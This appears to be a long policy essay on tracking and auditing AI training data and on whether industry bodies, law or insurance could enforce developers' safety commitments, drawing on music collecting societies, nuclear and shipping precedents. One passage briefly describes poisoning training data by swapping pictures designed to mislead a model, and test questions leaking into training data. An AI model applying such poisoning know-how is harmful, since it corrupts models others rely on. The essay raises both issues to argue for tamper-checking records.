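Newer standards give owners clearer ways to state their wishes. Content Credentials, from the industry coalition C2PA, attach a signed history to a file, including who made it and how they edited it. Anyone can check whether the history has changed since it was signed. But a signature proves who made a statement without proving that the statement is true, and a website may strip out the history when it resizes a picture.

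Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025) explains that RSL 1.0, the standard associated with the RSL Collective, lets a website publish terms that software can read, such as a requirement to give credit or pay for each crawl. When the final version appeared in December 2025, the RSL Collective (2025) reported endorsements from more than 1,500 organisations. Publishers have adopted it quickly, but that doesn't show that any crawler obeys the terms. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, notes that the internet engineers working on a formal opt-out standard are finding it hard to agree.

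All of these signals travel with a file or depend on a website, so a copy elsewhere can lose them. A European Commission study published in July 2026 proposes a registry that would identify works by their content, using a fingerprint that software calculates called the International Standard Content Code (ISCC). Unlike a checksum, this fingerprint stays similar if someone compresses, crops or lightly edits the file. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes the procedure. An owner calculates a work's fingerprint and records it in the registry with an opt-out. Before training, a developer calculates the fingerprint of each file it has collected and checks it against the registry.

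The registry would work better for blocking uses than for directing royalties. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, it would not decide who owns a work. If the software made one false match per million files, a developer checking a billion pictures would wrongly discard 1,000 of them, which hardly matters. If the same registry directed royalties, each false match could send money to the wrong person, and someone who registered another person's work could collect its royalties.

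An EU study suggests testing a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). Collecting societies would be natural candidates, since they already hold lists of their members' works. STM, a publishers' association, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the system would be expensive and would not settle whether AI companies comply. Pinsent Masons reports that the UK government considered a "do not train" registry and then shelved the wider opt-out plan, partly because opting out would burden individual creators.

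### What developers declare

The EU's template for public summaries of training data is the closest thing to a standard declaration. Providers have had to publish these summaries for new models since August 2025. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026. They found four, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and a similar document from Microsoft. By August 2026, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group could assess 39 summaries, but 20 were still missing.

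Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five early documents against 242 questions. Apertus, a Swiss research model, received 93 percent for transparency, and Microsoft's Phi-4 received 33 percent. Where the template asks about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document as its official summary. The scores measure how well a company filled in the form, so a high score doesn't rule out an omitted dataset.

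A truthful summary also leaves out most of what an owner needs. Kochetkov (2025) notes in *Who Owns the Knowledge?* that the template lets companies describe private datasets in general terms. The photographer would learn that a company used crawled web pages, but not whether it had used her heron photograph.

California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into broad categories, such as public material and data from partners.

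California lawmakers have also considered a bill, AB 412, that would make developers identify registered copyrighted works in their training data. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the bill, argues in a Techdirt article that the U.S. Copyright Office has no machine-readable list for developers to check against. This is a strong objection to requiring complete lists now, but also a reason to build a registry.

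The AI company xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets whose value depends on secrecy, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. xAI has told the court that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what to collect.

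Developers reasonably worry about revealing their data sources to competitors, and this is the best argument for a private certifier. A developer could show an auditor its full list in confidence, and the public would learn whether the list had passed.

### Auditing what outsiders can't observe

Music collecting societies don't need the help of cafés and radio stations to check what they play, but an auditor of training data needs access to the AI company's files, which the company can refuse.

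Fairly Trained, a non-profit, already certifies generative AI companies that agree to a review. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all of a model's training data to be provided under a contract with someone who holds the necessary rights, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. Any other models the developer builds on must meet the same requirements. The developer must also check its suppliers' rights and keep records for each training run.

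Fairly Trained reviews a company's written submission, may ask for more information, and repeats the assessment every year. This probably exposes careless companies, but the review depends heavily on what they choose to submit. A company with more than $10 million in revenue pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year, too little to fund a thorough search of a large training set. Under the system Fairtrade Canada describes for food and other goods, companies pay a fee based on sales and a separate organisation carries out the audits. Fees based on AI developers' sales could pay for more auditors, but the auditors would still depend on the developers' money.

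An auditor with access to the dataset could check a random sample instead of reading every file. Suppose a developer declares that at most one file in 1,000 lacks permission. If the true rate were higher, the chance of finding no such files in a random sample of 3,000 would be less than 5 percent, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A clean sample is therefore good evidence for the claim, whether the dataset holds a million files or a billion. But even if the claim is true, a dataset of a billion files could include a million that lack permission.

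The auditor would then have to trace the rights in each sampled file. In the 2023 audit, about 30% of the fine-tuning datasets still had no known licence after expert research. At that rate, about 900 of the 3,000 files would have none. The certifier could let developers count these as "unknown", which would weaken the certificate, or exclude them, which would leave far less data.

Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, took the strict approach and collected more than 132 million documents under a protocol for avoiding copyright and contract risks. They excluded Wikipedia because its licence requires credit and the Wikimedia Foundation told them that a general notice to customers would not be enough. Their ready-to-use selection has 580 billion tokens, at most 6 percent of what OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, though the whole collection runs to trillions. They report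 a significant amount of restricted material in Common Corpus, a rival collection that its makers describe as free of such content. They have an interest in that comparison because the two collections compete, but the dispute shows why a certifier would have to define "clean" precisely before starting work.

A random sample also proves nothing if the developer shows the auditor one dataset and trains on another. To prevent this, the developer could give the auditor checksums of its files before training. The auditor could later rerun a short stretch of training on those files from a saved copy of the model and check whether the resulting weights nearly match. This would require much more access than reviewing a written submission.

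### What tests of a finished model can reveal

Testing the finished model sometimes shows that a work was used in training, even without access to the training data, as in GEMA's cases against OpenAI and Suno. But failing to get a work out of a model doesn't prove that the work wasn't used, since most works leave no recoverable copy.

A more sensitive method, the membership test, checks whether a model finds a text unusually predictable. The tester calculates

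log *p*(text, under the model) − log *p*(text, under a comparison model)

where the comparison model has not trained on the text. A high score suggests that the model saw the text in training, but a famous novel could also score highly because thousands of websites quote it. Suitable comparison models are hard to find, and commercial services may not reveal the probabilities.

Even a test with a low error rate can produce mostly false matches when a developer used few of the works tested. Suppose a collecting society tests 100,000 books, of which a developer used 1,000. The test detects 80 percent of the used books and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. The society would flag 800 books correctly and 1,980 wrongly, so about seven in ten flags would be wrong. The test could help an auditor decide which files to ask about, but it could not justify billing the developer.

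Owners can get firmer evidence by planting a marker. A publisher generates 1,000 random sentences, puts one on its site and keeps the rest secret. If a later model assigns the published sentence the highest probability of the 1,000, there is a one in 1,000 chance that this happened by luck. The method works only for pages published after the publisher adopts it, and a model may not learn a sentence that appears only once in its training data. A positive result shows only that the developer used that page, not the rest of the site.

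An auditor needs the developer's records to determine whether the developer had permission, because no test of the model's answers can show this. Training on a bought copy of a novel has the same effect on a model as training on a pirated copy with the same text, yet the difference between the two led to Anthropic's settlement with authors.

### Who could compel access, and punish a false declaration

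A private body can make an audit a condition of a licence, as STIM does in a limited way by requiring approved software to run during training. But developers that train without a licence never agree to that condition, and they are the ones rights owners most want to inspect.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An employee who knows that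 a dataset came from a pirate library is the closest equivalent to a collecting society's inspector checking for music in a café.

The Commission can't do this work for every owner. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and the unit also has to assess dangerous capabilities. A law could delegate some of the work to private auditors. Kochetkov describes a British bill that Lord Holmes introduced in 2025. It would require audits by accredited third parties and reports to a public authority on all third-party training data. It is a private member's bill, and few of these become law.

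The European Parliament's proposed presumption of infringement could be more effective, because it would give developers a reason to open their records. A certificate would then be valuable evidence in court, so losing it would be a penalty. A café that loses its music licence has to stop playing music, but without such a rule, a developer that loses its certificate can keep selling its product.

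### Recognition by bodies abroad

A single audit of a training set could serve many countries, because an auditor can check the data wherever the developer keeps it. Music societies, by contrast, need foreign partners to inspect bars abroad. If Danish, German and Japanese bodies each demanded their own audit, the developer would pay three times for much the same work.

Developers who can choose their auditor may pick the most lenient one. The European Commission wanted online music services to be able to choose their collecting society, but choice is riskier with certificates because the developer pays the auditor and benefits from a weak audit, while any harm falls on copyright owners. Certifying bodies would need a contract that sets a common audit method and lets each body re-examine the others' cases.

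The bodies also couldn't promise to recognise one another's legal conclusions. Suppose a company copies the heron picture from a public page whose owner has not opted out. Training a commercial model on it would usually be lawful in Japan but would need permission in Britain. A certificate could instead record the source, the date, the licence and any opt-out, and each country's body would apply its own law to those facts. The bodies would need a common form for this, which doesn't exist yet. California's twelve topics, for example, differ from the EU's template.

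### Records for payment and records for safety

A collecting society needs to know who owns a work and how to pay them, while someone investigating a model's safety needs to know what the data contains and who could have tampered with it. A virology journal may be fully licensed and paid for and still contain information that a developer would rather keep out of a model. An anonymous forum post has no identifiable owner to pay, but an investigator may need to know when the developer copied it and whether anyone changed it afterwards.

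Payment records may not show that training data has been altered. If someone takes over an abandoned website and swaps its pictures for ones designed to mislead a model, the payment record may still name the original photographer. Only a checksum would reveal the change. Mahari and colleagues also mention the risk that poor records let test questions slip into the training data. A model can then score well on a test because it has seen the answers, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on the test but doesn't affect the royalties owed.

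Data with a clean record, or data that passes a developer's screening, can still harm the model that trains on it.

Records of whether data was licensed and records of whether it was tampered with could share a format and even a database, but they need different inspectors. A body that represents copyright owners has good reason to look for unlicensed books but much less reason to look for tampered files, because its members earn nothing from finding them.

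## Could an industry body enforce safety commitments?

Safety commitments are not backed by copyright. When a developer promises to test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, the promise protects millions of people who can't refuse the risk or charge for it, and who usually can't find out about it.

Unlike a music society, which inspects cafés that have no vote in it, a safety body would have the developers themselves as members, so they would be checking one another.

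The members of an industry body would have less reason than the public to prevent an accident, because most of the damage would fall on other people. Suppose skipping a test saves a developer $100 million and adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that costs the public $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, so the test is well worth running. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million and it comes out ahead by skipping the test.

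Breaches would also be hard to detect. An outsider would not notice if a developer shortened a test or let its engineers use a new model before testing it. Many commitments are vague, so even a developer's own staff might disagree about whether it had broken one.

### How patient a pact needs its members to be

Economists study promises like these as a repeated game, in which the same players play repeatedly and can punish a breach in later rounds. Suppose several developers agree to run expensive tests on every new model, and each round is one generation of models. A developer that keeps the pact earns 3 a round. One that skips the tests gets ahead of its rivals and earns 5 in that round. If the others find out, the pact collapses, and every developer races and earns 1 in each later round.

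How the developer chooses depends on how much it cares about the future. Let *δ* be the weight it puts on the next round, so that at *δ* = 0.9 it values 10 next round as much as 9 now. Breaking the pact gains it 2 immediately. Getting caught costs it 2 in every later round, which is worth 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. If the others catch each breach with probability *q*, keeping the pact pays when

*q* × 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2, or *δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*)

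| Chance of catching a breach | Smallest weight on the next round that sustains the pact |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.91 |

Collecting societies rank near the top of this table for their most important promise, which is to pay each other. A partner that sends no money is in breach within 90 days of its own distribution. CISAC's model contract lets a society consult its partner's records, and European societies publish audited reports every year. Partners would find it much harder to detect a skewed sample of the music bars play. But societies expect to deal with one another for decades, so even a modest chance of discovery gives them some reason to keep their promises.

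AI developers may be less patient. Suppose a developer would normally value the next round at 0.95 times the current one, but sees a 30 percent chance each round that one company will pull so far ahead that later rounds stop mattering. The value it places on the next round then drops to 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, and the pact holds only if the other developers catch at least half of all breaches.

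The payoffs also include only what developers earn. If racing mostly harms outsiders, each developer might earn 2.5 a round after the pact collapses, instead of 1. The threat of collapse is then so mild that the pact holds only if developers give future payoffs a weight of at least 0.8 when every breach is detected, and 0.94 when a quarter are.

Greater suspicion wouldn't solve the problem, because tests can raise false alarms. If every company complies but each round carries a 5 percent chance of a false accusation, a pact that ends at the first accusation will last 20 rounds on average. Ending the pact also hurts the companies that kept their word. An industry body that could fine or expel the offender would do better, if membership had benefits to lose.

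### Nuclear reactors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has the best reputation for safety of any industry body. The companies that ran American reactors founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. Every operator belongs. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the chief executives when they meet, so executives know which of their peers run plants badly.

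Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study, explains why nuclear operators accept enforcement by their own industry body. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. Federal law also requires every reactor's owner to help pay for a serious accident at any American reactor, and owners can now owe more than $150 million for each reactor they have.

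The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's own safety body, had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a harsh assessment of its management, and the two top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked at Peach Bottom once the regulator had shown that it could shut the plant.

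American reactors ran at under 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to say how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) contributed, because the regulator tightened its rules in the same years and owners learned to run their plants better. INPO also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

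Electricity companies in the 1980s mostly served separate regions, so they had little to lose by showing another company's engineer around the control room. But AI developers sell to the same customers, and an inspector would often need the details that a competitor would most like to have.

The nuclear operators took the model abroad. In 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends teams across borders to review plants. No regulator backs the association itself, and Tokyo Electric Power was a member when its reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011.

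### Ships

Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register, are private bodies that write technical rules for ships and inspect ships against those rules. A ship that loses its class certificate becomes very hard to insure or charter, and many governments also delegate their official inspections to these societies. An AI safety body would lack a certificate that customers and insurers insist on seeing.

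The weakness of classification societies is that shipowners choose and pay them. An owner who faces expensive repairs can look for a more lenient society. The tanker *Erika* switched to Italy's RINA in 1998 and broke up off Brittany in December 1999, polluting hundreds of kilometres of coast. French courts later held RINA partly responsible.

The leading societies, which together class over 90 percent of the world's cargo tonnage, belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). Its rules require an owner who switches societies to complete overdue repairs before the new one issues a full certificate. Port inspectors provide an independent check and can detain an unsafe ship even if its certificates are in order. European and North Atlantic port authorities publish how often they detain ships from each society, so the results of choosing a lenient one become public.

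The cooperation that stopped shipowners from shopping for a lenient inspector could also have stopped good new inspectors from getting started. The European Commission suspected that IACS had kept other societies from joining, taking part in its technical working groups and seeing the background documents to its standards. In 2009 IACS settled without a fine, promising objective membership criteria, access for non-members to the working groups and documents, and an independent appeals board.

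### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. During its first decade, the programme had no outside inspections or explicit penalties.

King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic releases that American plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others making similar products were more likely to be members, and members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Heavier polluters apparently found membership useful and its obligations light. A 2013 study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which accounted more carefully for differences between members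 and non-members, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

The same two researchers found in another study that members had roughly two-thirds fewer accidents than comparable plants. Pollution drifts to the neighbours, whereas an explosion can wreck the company's own plant and kill its own staff. If that explains the result, an AI industry body could do well against dangers that developers themselves face, such as the theft of their models, and badly against those that only outsiders face.

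### What AI developers have promised each other

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum funds safety research, publishes guidance on testing, and since 2025 has run an information-sharing arrangement for members covering threats and vulnerabilities. It doesn't judge whether members have kept their safety commitments.

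The most specific of those commitments date from an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later twenty, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Chinese and Middle Eastern companies signed as well as American and European ones, so the agreement came closer than most AI agreements to CISAC's geographical reach.

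Companies have a mixed record even on publishing their safety frameworks, which is the easiest part. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. xAI published a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the usual safety report weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, but it faced no penalty other than bad publicity.

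Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has kept the harder promise to hold a model back. Some frameworks also include an escape clause. OpenAI's, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to relax its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. This writes the repeated game into company policy, except that one rival's breach could excuse all the other companies.

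Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. The average score was a little over half the available points. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft. That may understate what they did, since companies rarely publish details of their security, but it shows how little an outsider could confirm.

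Developers have occasionally let rivals check their work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated misuse. This exchange of unflattering findings is the nearest thing in AI to one collecting society inspecting another's accounts. But the models tested were already on sale, and neither company saw the models the other was still training.

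### Evaluators inside the company

Independent verifiers could raise the chance of catching a breach. METR and Apollo Research test models for some developers before release, as do government institutes in Britain and the United States. These testers have usually had limited time and access, with the developer deciding what they could see.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could notice a skipped test or the internal use of an untested model, which no one outside the company could.

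The political scientist Dave Karpf, who asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should police itself at all, objects that an observer is not a regulator. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Amodei compares METR's monitoring to bank supervision, and replies that bank supervisors have an effect because serious government penalties back them up. In the game, embedded evaluators raise *q* but don't settle what happens after they catch someone. Karpf is right about that gap, but the evaluators are still useful. A penalty requires someone to discover the breach, and if evaluators could publish what they found, an offender would at least lose some customers and staff.

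### A standards body without a regulator

The most ambitious plan is for a standing organisation. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American body, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

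FINRA is an industry body that polices American brokers. The law requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker whom FINRA expels loses that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

The Trump administration considered a Finra-like watchdog for AI, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three policy experts argued that the design choices made in July would determine whether it worked. The plan then stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. Gold (2026) adds in *Top AI companies have discussed creating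 their own standards body* that Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are going ahead without the government on a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they hope to launch by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, explain how developers should keep their earlier promises, and accredit auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

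SAFA would take on FINRA's tasks without compulsory membership or a supervising agency. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first evaluations, and that the working group hasn't settled who would be a member or whether SAFA would run tests itself. The group has discussed METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser. This would bring in expertise, but METR might end up assessing companies for a body that those companies fund.

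On 29 September 2026, five days after the first report on SAFA, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Meta signed the accord, though it was not part of SAFA. The White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

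The EU and California already back similar commitments with legal penalties. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet the AI Act's duties, including risk assessments and incident reports for the most capable models. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the duties also apply to companies that don't sign. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

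| Arrangement | Who checks compliance | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No one | None |
| Seoul commitments | Researchers and journalists, from public documents | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | Company boards, internal and outside auditors | None while it remains voluntary |
| SAFA, planned | Auditors it accredits | Not yet set out |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
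| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Amodei's speed limit and the charge of capture

Amodei no longer relies on voluntary measures alone. In November 2026 he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors, and government power over the pace of development. Under the speed limit, a developer might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

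Anthropic also applied some of this to itself. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company that slows down alone has little effect because its rivals continue.

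David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that the leading companies would write rules that suited themselves and burdened everyone else. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez, who competes with them, accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them.

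The charge of capture has some force, since an embedded evaluator or a large audit costs a small developer proportionally more than it costs Google, and the IACS case shows how an industry safety body can shut out newcomers. But it is a stronger objection to SAFA than to Amodei's law. SAFA's founders would write its rules and pay for it, while a legislature can exempt small developers, and SB 53's heaviest duties already apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Karpf raises a separate concern about motive, that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive asked for a slower one. That is a good reason to have someone else draft the law, but it isn't evidence that the speed limit is a bad idea.

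### A shared secret about encryption

A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December gives a clear recent example of rivals showing restraint together (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

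*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the administration coordinated their announcements after a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptographic research. The statement announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

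This was easier than a pact on dangerous capabilities in general because the weaknesses threatened the companies' own systems, which they now plan to move to newer encryption by mid-2027, and because cryptographers already have a custom of telling defenders first. Even so, outsiders have to take most of it on trust. The companies say they reported the findings promptly but won't publish exactly when they made them, so nobody without access can work out how long they waited.

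### When a safety pact breaks competition law

The conditions that let songwriters pool their rights don't easily apply to AI safety commitments. A blanket licence gives users something that no songwriter could sell alone, whereas a joint pause by AI developers gives customers less of what they already buy. American courts allow competitors to write standards together but are deeply suspicious of agreements to hold back a product, even for a good cause.

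In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price before the Supreme Court, arguing that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider this argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let firms argue that competition itself is dangerous. If that reasoning applies to AI, developers couldn't defend a joint slowdown by proving that racing each other is unsafe.

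Companies have also used safety cooperation as cover for collusion. In 1969 the US government accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust fumes to delay equipment that would have reduced them, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. Companies can rig standards votes too. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with 230 new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and won the vote by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable.

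On 18 September 2026 four consumers filed an antitrust suit in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint treats Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow down and the other companies' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said two days later that his company wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs use both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk.

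The European Commission lost most of its case against the music societies because it could show only that they had behaved alike. The plaintiffs here have the executives' public statements, but no internal documents or minutes. In those statements the executives agree that everyone should slow down, but the plaintiffs will probably have to show an agreement on who will slow down, when and by how much. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under the engineers' case they don't need to.

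#### Safe harbours

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a panel of unnamed antitrust experts on this question. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law and wanted guidance from the agencies instead. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that letting agencies weigh safety against competition would bring every other social goal into antitrust law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

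Several kinds of protection already exist, but all are incomplete. Companies can submit a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter stating whether the department intends to object. Such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented September's lawsuit. A 1984 federal law, extended in 2004, limits the damages that registered standards organisations can owe, but the extension doesn't protect the companies that take part in them.

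European law leaves more room for safety agreements between companies. In 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient machines, because the reductions in electricity use and pollution outweighed the loss of choice. AI developers who agreed not to build a dangerous type of model could cite that decision, although they would have to show benefits that are harder to measure than electricity savings.

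Sharing test methods, reporting incidents and accrediting auditors therefore look defensible in both places, provided outsiders can take part. Agreeing on release dates or the pace of training does not look defensible, at least in the United States. Developers may lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because American antitrust law protects joint petitions to the government, and they could obey such a law without any agreement among themselves. Amodei's proposed legislation therefore carries much less antitrust risk than the voluntary pact that his earlier essay seemed to invite.

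### Finding a penalty that bites

A music society can withhold something that its users need. A safety body would have to borrow such a thing from somebody else.

Data licences are the obvious thing to withhold, because collecting societies already control them. A society could sell training rights only to developers that hold a current safety certificate. But a developer won't spend €100 million keeping a promise to save a licence it values at €10 million, and in much of the world it can train without one. Societies would also resist, because their members want the fees. ASCAP's consent decree obliges it to license anyone who asks, and EU law requires objective and non-discriminatory terms. Societies that jointly refused a developer could face an antitrust case.

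Restricting access to computing power would be a stronger means of enforcement, because every frontier developer needs advanced chips and few companies supply them. Those suppliers are reluctant to turn customers away, though, and some of the largest cloud companies build frontier models themselves, so a government would probably have to impose the restrictions.

Insurance gave INPO and the classification societies much of their influence. Shipping insurers have centuries of losses to learn from, but there is no claims history for a catastrophe caused by AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. But the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells audits together with insurance for companies that use AI agents. That may push those companies to prevent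 ordinary failures, such as a chatbot promising a refund it shouldn't. It won't do the same for a $500 billion accident, because no insurer would write a policy that large and a developer would be bankrupt long before paying the claim.

The nuclear industry's shared liability for accidents is a more promising model. Suppose five developers each had to contribute up to $20 billion after a catastrophe that any of them caused. A breach that raised the chance of such a catastrophe by one in 1,000 would then cost each of the other four an expected $20 million. Together they would have reason to spend up to $80 million to stop it, and they are best able to recognise a skipped test. The scheme would have to be created by law, because no developer would volunteer to pay for a rival's disaster.

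#### What a state can add

A state can also penalize companies for breaking promises they have already made. American consumer law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against a company that deceives customers, which could include advertising a safety policy it doesn't follow. California's SB 53 does this more directly, but its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a developer that might save $100 million by skipping a test. A fine at the EU's rate of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

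In the repeated game, a pact under which a quarter of breaches are caught fails if a developer values the next round's earnings at 0.5 times the current round's, because the pact holds only if that weight is at least 0.8. With the weight at 0.5, the pact would hold if a developer caught breaching it had to pay a fine of at least 12, or four rounds of normal earnings, in the next round. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of detection to 50 percent, a fine of 4 would be enough. Inspection and fines can partly substitute for each other, so a government could set smaller fines if an industry body inspected well.

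Drawing on the history of finance, Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, also thinks self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants rules that make the laboratories' decisions serve the public interest. INPO's experience at Peach Bottom supports both views.

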